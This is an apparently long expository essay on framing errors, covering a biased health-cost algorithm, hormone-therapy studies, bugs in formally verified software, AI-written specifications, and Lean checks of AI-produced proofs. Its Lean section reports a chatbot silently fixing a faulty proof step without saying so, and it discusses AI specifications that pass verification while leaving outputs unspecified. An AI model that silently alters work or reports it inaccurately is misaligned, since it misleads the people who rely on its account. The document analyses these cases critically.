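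The algorithm used insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling the others who scored above the 55th percentile. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

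A check on the algorithm's accuracy would not have revealed this. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to have similar costs, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on those who were Black. The researchers point to unequal access to care as one likely reason, since a patient who can't get to a clinic costs the insurer very little, however ill they are. They also point to lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat patients.

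The researchers exposed the error by using medical records with diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which showed how ill the patients were independently of how much anyone had spent on them. They also had to compare patients by race. An average over all patients would have looked reassuring, because sicker people did tend to have higher scores.

To test their explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the algorithm repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The company and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the company's measure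 of the bias by 84%.

This evidence is unusually clear because the result changed with the formulation while the programming stayed the same. The new target, the number of chronic conditions, may still not have been the right one. It is also a proxy, and two people with the same number may need very different amounts of help. There was some reason to choose cost, since one purpose of these programmes is to save money. The algorithm would have suited a company that wanted to forecast spending. The error was using that forecast to decide who most needed care.

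### Two versions of the hormone question

By the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. Much of the evidence came from observational studies, in which researchers follow people without deciding who gets a treatment. One of the largest was the Nurses' Health Study in the United States. Grodstein and colleagues (2000) followed 70,533 of its participants after menopause and found that women taking hormones had a 39% lower risk of major coronary events, such as heart attacks, than women who had never taken them. The researchers adjusted for age, smoking and other known risks.

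The Women's Health Initiative researchers then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo, and stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years because the harms outweighed the benefits. They reported in 2002 that coronary heart disease was 29% more common in the hormone group. The absolute difference was small, at 37 cases a year per 10,000 women compared with 30. In a later analysis, Manson and colleagues (2003) put the overall increase at 24% and found that the risk was highest in the first year, at 81% above the placebo group's.

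One popular explanation was that women who chose hormones were already healthier and better off, in ways the researchers had not fully measured. If so, the observational studies had failed because the researchers assumed the groups were more similar than they were. Hernán and colleagues (2008), in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*, proposed that much of the gap came instead from the question the studies addressed.

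The analysis of the nurses had compared women who had never used hormones with current users, many of whom had been taking them for years. Any woman who had a heart attack soon after starting might have stopped, died or become ineligible for the analysis, so the current users were partly a group of survivors. The trial compared women who were about to start with similar women who were not. This comparison is closer to the decision a woman and her doctor have to make, and it includes the dangerous early period.

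Hernán and colleagues reanalyzed the nurses' data to answer the same question as the trial. They selected women who had not recently used hormones and who would have met entry criteria similar to the trial's, and grouped them by whether they started therapy during the next interval between questionnaires. They then followed both groups, keeping each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped therapy, as in the standard analysis of a trial. They repeated this for each new interval, which turned the study into a sequence of imitation trials.

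Most of the apparent protection disappeared. Over the whole follow-up, women who started hormones had 0.96 times the rate of coronary heart disease of women who did not (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.18). In the first two years the ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20). The intervals were too wide for the nurses' data alone to establish early harm, but the data no longer supported a claim of large benefit and were compatible with the trial. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the remaining disagreement.

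The trial exposed the error by measuring what happened to comparable women from the day they started treatment. Researchers could have gotten a similar answer from the nurses' data years earlier if they had asked the question this way. But Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result when they designed their analysis, so their success is less impressive than a prediction would have been. Researchers can reduce this problem by writing a protocol that fixes the question before they see the results.

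The trial also had its own framing, because its participants were 63 years old on average, while many women consider hormones around menopause, usually about a decade earlier. When Hernán and colleagues divided the nurses by time since menopause, the ratio was 0.84 for those who started hormones within 10 years and 1.12 for those who started later. Both confidence intervals included 1, or no effect, so the nurses' data did not show whether hormones protect the hearts of women who start early.

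## Formally verified software and AI-written specifications

The failure records mix framing errors with execution errors, and people often disagree about which is which. Formally verified software makes the two easier to separate. Once a computer has checked a proof that a program meets its specification, hardly any execution errors under that specification should remain. Most of the faults people still find should therefore be in the specification or the proof's assumptions.

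### What a proof of a program relies on

Such a proof usually shows that if the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q. The precondition P describes the permitted inputs, and the postcondition Q describes the acceptable outputs. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, P might be that the list isn't empty, and Q that the output is in the list and no number in the list exceeds it. The proof covers every list that satisfies P, including ones no tester would try.

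Besides the specification, anyone who relies on the proof trusts the engineers' model of how the processor, operating system, network and disk behave. They also trust tools such as the proof checker and, often, the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions. Engineers call all of this the trusted computing base.

A proof about software can depend on many assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation catalogued those behind one recent proof about SP1, software that imitates a type of processor called RISC-V. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. It depends on the correctness of Lean's core checker, the software that extracted SP1's design into Lean, and the proof team's own translation of the official RISC-V description. It also depends on memory behaving consistently and on certain lookup tables being correct.

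People must make many of these choices before any proving starts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Engineers must decide whether to prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or something else. They must also decide whether a request for memory can fail and which operations can be interrupted halfway.

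### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research prototypes that came with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers, which have to stay consistent even when some crash or messages go missing. Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of the same data on several servers and make them look like one server to the user. The third, Chapar, stores data with a weaker guarantee, roughly that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

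The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while duplicating and reordering messages and causing disk errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also looked for bugs reported in unverified systems. They spent more than eight months searching for mistakes in the protocols, the rules the servers follow to exchange messages and agree.

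They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Two were in specifications and three were in verification tools, two of which could lead a tool to accept an incorrect program. The other 11 were in the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network, the disk and other parts of the outside world.

One of the shim bugs could crash a Verdi server. Clients sent their requests over TCP, a standard method of moving data between computers. TCP delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one request ends and the next begins. A program reads the bytes by calling an operating system function, which returns whatever has arrived so far. The server's programmers had assumed that one call always returns a whole request. If only 1,400 bytes of a 2,000-byte request had arrived, the server would try to decode the fragment, fail and crash. The remedy is to store the bytes until the rest of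 the request arrives.

The proof about how Verdi handles requests was still valid because the verified code never received a request. In the W, S, R argument, the program met S, but W was false.

These results are good evidence that proofs work where engineers apply them. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and Fonseca and colleagues found many protocol bugs when they analysed known bugs in mature unverified systems. The comparison slightly favours the prototypes, because people had used the unverified systems for years and reported bugs, but the researchers searched hard for bugs in the prototypes too. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

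The bugs that remained after the proofs came from mistaken assumptions, mostly in interface code of only a few hundred lines, but not all of them were framing errors in the ordinary sense. Verdi, for example, erased its old backup of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost the data. This was a coding mistake in a part of the system that nobody had verified, and the engineers would probably have caught it if they had specified the backup code and tried to prove it correct. Large messages also crashed Verdi's servers because its developers had assumed that every message would fit into a network packet, whereas IronFleet's developers had proved this for their own system.

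The two specification bugs are closer to framing errors. IronFleet's server ensured that a request sent twice took effect only once, which matters if a client resends "add one to the counter" because the first reply got lost. But the specification did not require this. The researchers switched the safeguard off by changing seven lines, and the weakened server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that the application could remove duplicates itself. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. The two groups disagreed about what the specification should require, which the proof could not settle.

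The other specification bug was in an example program for Chapar. An assertion, a condition that the programmer expects to hold, was meant to check that a photo was visible to anyone who could see the post announcing it. Because of a wrong variable name, it checked the post again instead. The program had just established that the post was there, so the assertion was always true. Neither bug made the existing software misbehave, but either could have let a faulty version pass verification.

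Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues did not look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. A more recent case includes a bug of that kind. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved it correct in Lean. A tester then ran the software 105 million times with Claude's help. According to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), there were no memory errors in the application code. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code for compiled Lean programs.

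### What a theorem about 123 libraries covers

Until recently, proofs of this kind took experts years, so engineers produced few of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

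The team automatically converted the libraries' existing fuzz tests into formal specifications instead of writing a new specification for each library, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Fuzz tests are short programs that feed a library large numbers of random or altered inputs and check for crashes. The libraries already had these tests because they belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs them continuously. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof, which the proof checker Rocq verified.

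Each theorem is about one of 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test passes its input to a library. It shows that for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory (for instance by reading past the end of a buffer) or violating an assertion in its code. A fuzz test can try only some of those inputs. The theorem assumes that the program runs as a single thread on a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory, and that the team's models of the processor and of Linux are accurate.

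The theorem doesn't apply to parts of the library that the test never calls, to larger inputs or to programs with several threads. It also doesn't strictly apply to the copies of the library that most people run, because most laptops and phones don't use RISC-V processors and a compiler produces different instructions for them. Where Claude fixed bugs before completing a proof, the proof covers only the fixed version. Most importantly, the theorem doesn't establish that the library does its job. Unless an assertion checks the output, the theorem could hold for a decompression library that returned the wrong file every time.

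Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers errors of that last kind. A logic bug is behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work, such as a login page accepting an expired password. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, because the program keeps running normally. For the same reason, a no-crash theorem will usually not rule them out.

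Still, the choice of property was sensible. Hardly anyone wants a library to crash, and developers had already picked out the functions worth testing, so nobody had to rely on an AI model to work out what each library was for. Because the proofs are about compiled code, engineers also don't have to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a main reason for a similar project on x86 processors, which are far more widely used.

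When a good specification existed, Claude could also prove that code met it, not just that the code would not crash. OpenNET reports that the team used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Most software has no such standard, so its specification has to be written, increasingly by an AI model.

### How faithful AI-written specifications are

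Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for AI models because the proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. No equivalent tool checks whether a specification is faithful.

A verifier can even accept a program whose output nobody has specified. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but notes that people mean many different things by "formally verified". *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an existing method in which an AI model solves simple programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and a compiler then translates the solutions into Python. On one standard set of tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those accepted, 94.7% had no postcondition, so the verifier checked such things as whether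 the program would eventually stop, but not whether its answer was correct.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately written specification, but this figure is harder to interpret. The researchers' check looks only for the reference, so it rejects a program with a good postcondition written inline and accepts one whose postcondition refers to an empty condition. The researchers also point out that the prompt they reused contained an example without a postcondition, so the model was following instructions.

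Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which does require each program to refer to its specification. Still, 11% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. If the tests and tools were correct, these programs met specifications that didn't capture the task. The researchers give the example of a specification for finding the largest number in a list that requires only an output of zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3 and 7 satisfies it.

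Agarwal and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly. They asked AI agents to write a specification for each of 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces, using Verus, a verification system for Rust programs. The agents could run the verifier on sample cases and revise their work. The researchers then converted each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete examples, and tested it on four kinds of hidden cases.

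| Test case | What a faithful specification does | Consequence of getting it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accepts it | The proof doesn't cover that input |
| Invalid input | Rejects it | A correct program may fail, because it must also handle inputs that should never occur |
| Valid input with a correct output | Accepts it | A correct program may fail |
| Valid input with a wrong output | Rejects it | A wrong program may pass |

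A specification counted as faithful only if it gave the right answer on every case. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the tasks, while other leading models succeeded on 51.1–57.8% and open models on 21.5–25.5%. Agents often failed to specify problems for which they could write a correct program.

These rates are probably too high for the models tested, because measured success fell steadily as the researchers added more varied test cases. Some of the most useful cases came from "hacks", inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's solutions, which exposed faults that the official tests had missed. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, though, and may well do better. Codeforces problems are also more precise than ordinary software requests, which have no archive of hacks to test the result against.

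Asking another AI model to judge the specifications was less reliable. It missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, set out to compare several measures of quality on 350 tasks in Lean. They tried four ways of getting GPT-5.6 to write the specifications. Depending on the method and the set of tasks, 69–96% of attempts passed Lean's type check, which confirms that a statement is well formed. The study gives no reliable rate of faithfulness. The researchers had behavioural test results for only 189 of the tasks, and 357 of the 469 attempts that did not pass these tests had hit errors in the testing software itself. The other 112 did not provide enough evidence of a real fault.

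Nair and colleagues give more informative examples. They wrote one specification by hand that accepted every correct output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, giving it perfect scores on both measures. But its precondition rejected every input the program was supposed to handle, so a proof against it would be worthless. Because they constructed this case to show a gap in the usual scores, it isn't evidence of how often AI models make the mistake.

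In another example, the fault was in the reference specification, which was supplied with the tasks as the correct answer. The task was to calculate the area of a triangle from its base and height. The reference was supposed to treat a base of zero separately, but because of a misplaced condition, it placed no requirement on the area for any other base. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it would accept an area of 999. GPT-5.6's specification correctly required 3. A benchmark that scored specifications by their agreement with the reference would have marked GPT-5.6's wrong.

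AI models also write the specifications that engineers use to reason about how existing systems behave. Tolmach and Klaus describe a project, SysMoBench, in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database etcd implements the Raft protocol. Claude returned essentially the specification in the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Leading models' specifications scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on conformance to the real code.

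### How formalising brings mistakes to light

AI could nevertheless reduce framing errors, because formalising work is now practical for more people. Smith points out that attempting a proof forces people to spell out their assumptions, but this was of limited use when the attempt took months. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, wanted to show that the fees for any transaction the network accepts can be paid when the transaction is carried out. In July 2025, its engineers spent four person-weeks proving this by hand for a model of the system. The company says it would not be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof.

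Formalising can also improve AI review. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review but found them when asked to construct proofs about the same kind of code. This is probably because a proof checker rejects any proof that leaves out an awkward case, which a reviewer can skip. But constructing a proof takes much longer than reading code, and an equally long review might have found some of the bugs.

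Other teams report similar results. OpenNET says that in the 123-library project, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML parser libexpat. Tolmach and Klaus say that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise part of the company's own software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but don't think such a run can show that the code is correct. This distinction is reasonable because an engineer can confirm a reported bug by running the program, while a finished proof may rest on a misreading of the code.

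Researchers can also formalise the reasoning behind a program. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a compiler that relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that had not yet been peer-reviewed. The team used Claude to formalise the main theorems in Lean as an additional check. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for thorough peer review.

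## Machine-checked mathematics produced by AI

Unlike a proof about a program, a proof in pure mathematics needs no assumptions about processors, disks or networks. Once a computer has checked the proof, the main remaining risk is that it proves something other than the announced theorem. AI systems produced hundreds of machine-checked proofs in 2026, and some led to public disputes about what the computer had checked.

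### What Lean establishes

The proofs in these disputes are written in Lean, which dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). An author writes the formal statement using new definitions or ones from Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A small program called the kernel checks the proof. If the kernel accepts it, the statement follows from the definitions and Lean's axioms. Authors can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry". *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) points out that a project can compile even though its central theorem depends on such a step. Readers can find these gaps by having Lean list the axioms behind a theorem.

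The kernel can also have bugs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) describe a series of them found in the summer of 2026. Lean accepted invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. An independent checker called Nanoda missed the errors too, a common-mode failure that DeMillo and Lipton attribute to shared blind spots. Programmers can fix such bugs once they are found, but even a perfect kernel would not show whether the formal statement is the same as the announced theorem, or whether the formal proof follows the argument in the written paper.

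These two questions are separate, though people often confuse them. OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December 2026, is a good example. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to the standard sphere for the purposes of calculus. OpenAI published two arguments against it, but Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that only one has a Lean proof. That proof is enough to settle the conjecture, but it doesn't support the other argument, which could contain a mistake even though its conclusion is right. (Morrison helped to develop the methods behind that other argument and has started a project to formalise it.) According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the papers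 also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, while Lean accepted a proof of one.

### A wrong Goldbach statement, line by line

The Goldbach conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. For example, 20 is 7 + 13. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version to see whether Lean would certify it. In ordinary language, the formal statement amounts to this:

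1. Take any natural number n.
2. Suppose that n is even and at least 6.
3. Then there are numbers p and q, both prime and neither equal to 2,
4. such that (p + q) − n = 0.

The first three lines are what a mathematician would expect. (When n is at least 6, neither prime can be 2, because the other would then be an even number larger than 2.) For ordinary integers, line 4 would mean p + q = n. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. Line 4 therefore holds whenever p + q is at most n.

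The proof uses p = 3 and q = 3 every time. Both are prime and neither is 2, so they satisfy line 3. If n is 20, line 4 requires 6 − 20 to be zero, and in Lean it is. The same happens for every other even number from 6 up. Karazoupis added no axioms and left no steps unfinished, and the proof passed all six kernel checks. He then tested the pair against 999,998 even numbers using ordinary integer arithmetic. The pair had the right sum for only one of them, which must be 6.

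Lean's check was correct, because the formal statement is true. A reader who tried n = 20 would quickly see the problem, but one who heard only that Lean had accepted a proof of Goldbach would be badly misled.

Because Karazoupis planted the fault, the experiment doesn't show how often such faults occur by accident. Accidental faults could easily occur, since Lean often returns a default value where ordinary mathematics would leave something undefined. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) give the example of the square root, which Lean takes to be 0 for negative numbers. They also show a simpler way to weaken a theorem, which is to add a condition. For any two non-negative numbers a and b, the square root of ab is at most their average. If an AI agent adds the condition that both numbers are at least 1, it can still prove the inequality, but the theorem no longer covers pairs such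 as 1/2 and 1/3.

### How often the statement is not the announced theorem

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts that offered full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. By November, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. The Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, reported that in around 38 of these (13%) the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the blog gives the example of a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The paper claims to prove the conjecture without restriction, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. The blog adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise and had published the code it had. The presence of Lean code therefore did not guarantee that Lean had checked a paper's main theorem.

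Mickus and Petkevičius audited a smaller project in more detail. Contributors to the Prove2Me platform were looking for ways to multiply very large numbers faster than the best known methods, and had divided the work into ten "missions". The platform marked 88% of the individual entries and five of the ten missions as proved. The formal statement matched the full claim in three of those five missions, but the other two proved the claim only for particular fixed numbers. In a separate session, an AI model produced 21 valid theorems but made no progress on its assigned target. Counting checked theorems would have made both the project and the session look more successful than they were.

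The public website Left to Solve invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a blog post by DeMillo, reports that the site lists 45,232 problems and that news coverage on 1 December described 2,616 as solved. According to DeMillo, thousands of submissions that passed the mechanical check still need judgement, and reviewers have already classified many as addressing the wrong question. DeMillo doesn't say how many, and is a committed critic of automated proof, so the post is evidence that this happens but not of how often.

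*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes an earlier dispute over Meta's announcement that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users objected in an online discussion. One examined a book for which Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements, and could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another found that the AI had succeeded only with results already in Mathlib. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful.

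Researchers who formalise papers for a living seem to have the same trouble. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean project for research in economics and computation, reports that errors and imprecision in matching statements are the most common problem its developers have found. For instance, the formal statement sometimes assumes a claim that should have been proved.

The HumanLean audit found no errors in a test on nine papers. This is encouraging, but if 28% of such papers contained an error, a random sample of nine would still have none about one time in 20.

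### The Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that smooth solutions can blow up in finite time, which settled one of the best-known problems in mathematics. In a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI said the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version of the proof.

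Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct and make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They argue that readers cannot trust the written proof merely because Lean accepted a different one.

In one example, a chatbot was given a faulty proof that the cubic x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the cubic as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean proof as a check on the original argument would have concluded that the faulty factorisation was correct.

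The Navier-Stokes paper compares one lemma with the closest Lean theorem found. The lemma bounds the first m derivatives of a function's transform by the first m + 4 derivatives of the function. The Lean theorem needs the first m + 5 because its proof adds up a different series. In a second example, both the bound and the proof method differ.

These comparisons are specific and other specialists can repeat them, but they don't show that the written lemma is false. The extra derivative probably didn't harm the theorem either, since the functions involved are smooth and have as many derivatives as needed. But anyone reusing the four-derivative version elsewhere would have to check the written proof. The mismatch is unsurprising, since an AI model that succeeds whenever Lean accepts a proof of the right statement doesn't need to preserve the original argument, especially if that argument is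 wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also have a theoretical result, which they summarise by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem". Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then makes a trivial remark about that number. If no such n exists, the remark doesn't refer to anything, and a faithful translator should decline to translate it. A careless translator could use a Lean function that returns 0 when there is no smallest number, and Lean would accept the remark. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether n exists, even with a device that could determine whether any given program stops. With more elaborate definitions, they can make the problem as hard as they like.

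This result assumes a translator that is never wrong and always either gives a faithful translation or says that none is possible. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes replies "I don't know", and it doesn't predict how often AI models will mistranslate the papers that mathematicians actually write. A careful human translator who met such a definition would probably ask the author to show that the number exists, and an AI model could do the same.

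### The Connes counterexample

Nielsen's objection to another OpenAI result may be more serious, because it concerns the theorem itself. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and two different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if a group is ICC, meaning that every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, and also has property (T), a kind of rigidity. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample, with about 37,000 lines of Lean code.

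J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied the next day with a paper arguing that the counterexample fails. As 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, reports, Nielsen argued that one of OpenAI's groups has neither property. Since Lean had accepted the proof, Nielsen suggested three explanations:

- The code's definition of property (T) is not the usual one.
- The proof covers only part of the group.
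- The group in the code is not the one in the written explanation.

Nielsen formalised the objections in Lean too, and concluded that the conjecture was still open, according to the abstract quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026).

The three explanations would have different consequences. If the definition of property (T) were wrong, Lean would have checked the wrong theorem. But if the Lean theorem states only that two suitable groups exist, the conjecture would be false even if they aren't the groups in the written explanation, and only that explanation would need correcting. Nielsen's Lean proof also needs a faithful formalisation, because it can show that a certain group lacks the two properties but not that this is the group in OpenAI's theorem. Nielsen acknowledged not having checked the second group independently. Nielsen's paper also apparently left unresolved how two parts of the construction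 fit together, which determines whether OpenAI's lemmas cover every element of the first group.

Later work does not support the objection. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a different counterexample, found mainly with AI and drafted before OpenAI's announcement. Zhou had Lean check selected parts of the argument. Zhou's counterexample disproves the conjecture regardless of whether OpenAI's groups do. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties, and explains that they differ from each other because one contains elements of order four and the other does not. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, also credits OpenAI with disproving the conjecture. Nobody seems to have published a point-by-point reply to Nielsen, so it is unclear where the objection goes wrong, but mathematicians now treat the conjecture as false.

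### An error that formal checking catches

In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error. The papers addressed the intended problems but contained a false step, so the error was in execution. A proof checker's kernel would reject a step that depended on the wrong sign. This makes the withdrawals better evidence for using a proof checker than for the conclusion DeMillo and Lipton draw from them, that the whole process of automated proof is fragile.

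The cubic example suggests, however, that an AI model translating a paper with a wrong sign into Lean might repair the step without telling anyone. The Lean proof would then be valid even though the paper still contained the error. If the wrong sign had made the theorem false, the model could not repair the proof without changing the statement.

### Whether the statement is easier to check than the proof

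The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that a proof becomes convincing through a social process in which people read, criticise and reuse it. They now apply this argument to AI. They argue that the formal specification of an open problem is itself "a massive, delicate software artifact", with many places where an assumption can go unnoticed, so mathematicians must spend days studying the definitions before they know whether the AI has addressed the right question. They add that a proof nobody can read is of little use even if its specification is perfect.

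The main example is Euler's formula for solid shapes with flat faces, which states that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But the total is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside. Euler had assumed a solid in one piece without holes, and mathematicians took another hundred years to settle on a definition that excluded the exceptions.

The example is less damaging to formal proof than DeMillo and Lipton suggest. Euler had no proof checker, and the hidden assumption survived in ordinary mathematics for decades. To formalise the theorem, Euler would have had to define "solid". If the definition had included picture frames, the theorem would have been false and no proof of it would have passed the checker. People would still have had to decide which solids the theorem should cover, but they might have noticed the problem sooner.

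A direct reply to their argument is that a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once Lean has accepted a complete proof, a reader needs to inspect only the final statement and the definitions it uses. The reader can skip the intermediate lemmas because even a very strange one cannot make a faithful final statement false.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best case for this reply. Bastounis and colleagues report that Anthropic's formalisation takes 13 million lines of Lean, which nobody is likely to read. But the theorem is only that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a Lean user could check a formal version of that statement in a few minutes. The case also contradicts DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will never give a clean result for a truly interesting theorem. The Goldbach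 example shows that a short statement can be wrong, but anyone who knows how Lean subtracts could find the fault in its single line.

The reply is weaker when a statement depends on many layers of definitions. The Connes theorem might also fit on a few lines, but a reader would have to check what the code means by a von Neumann algebra, by property (T) and by two algebras being the same. Each of those definitions uses others. On Prove2Me, Mickus and Petkevičius had to inspect a formal model of a computer as well as the statements about multiplication. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) likewise describes an AI auditor that was instructed to look for subtle errors in the definitions as well as the theorems.

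The source of the definitions matters as much as their number. Mathlib's maintainers have reviewed the definitions in the library, and other people have probably used them to prove familiar results, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake. An AI model may have written a new definition for a single theorem, and perhaps nobody else has used it. To be sure of such a theorem, a reader has to understand the new definition well enough to judge it, and only a few people may be able to do that in a specialised field.

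## Experiments that give many workers the same task

Investigators usually see only one attempt at a rocket's software or a mathematical proof. They may be able to show that its framing was wrong, but not whether other people would have framed the problem the same way. Researchers can find out by giving many people or AI agents the same task and comparing the results. In some experiments, everyone works from the same specification. In others, everyone gets the same data and question but must decide how to turn the question into a calculation.

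### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming is a way to protect a system against software faults. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and chooses the output by vote. This works best if the versions fail independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in 10,000 would then both fail on only one input in 100 million.

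Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and did not communicate. Each version ran on one million test inputs. Individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

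*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports that six of the 27 versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no faults. Knight and Leveson attributed the shared failures to similar mistakes by the programmers, not to the specification, which had been through careful independent review. Critics questioned whether students' programs were a realistic test.

A theoretical result by Eckhardt and Lee, which Bishop summarises, explains how programmers who never communicate can still fail together. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. If some inputs are harder than others, θ varies from input to input, and the chance that two versions both fail on a random input is:

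E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average of θ over all inputs and Var(θ) is its variance. The independence assumption leaves out the variance. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, that each version has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on a hard input, and that no version fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 10,000 on average, but two versions fail together on one in 100,000, which is 1,000 times as often as independence implies. This can happen even if the specification contains no mistakes.

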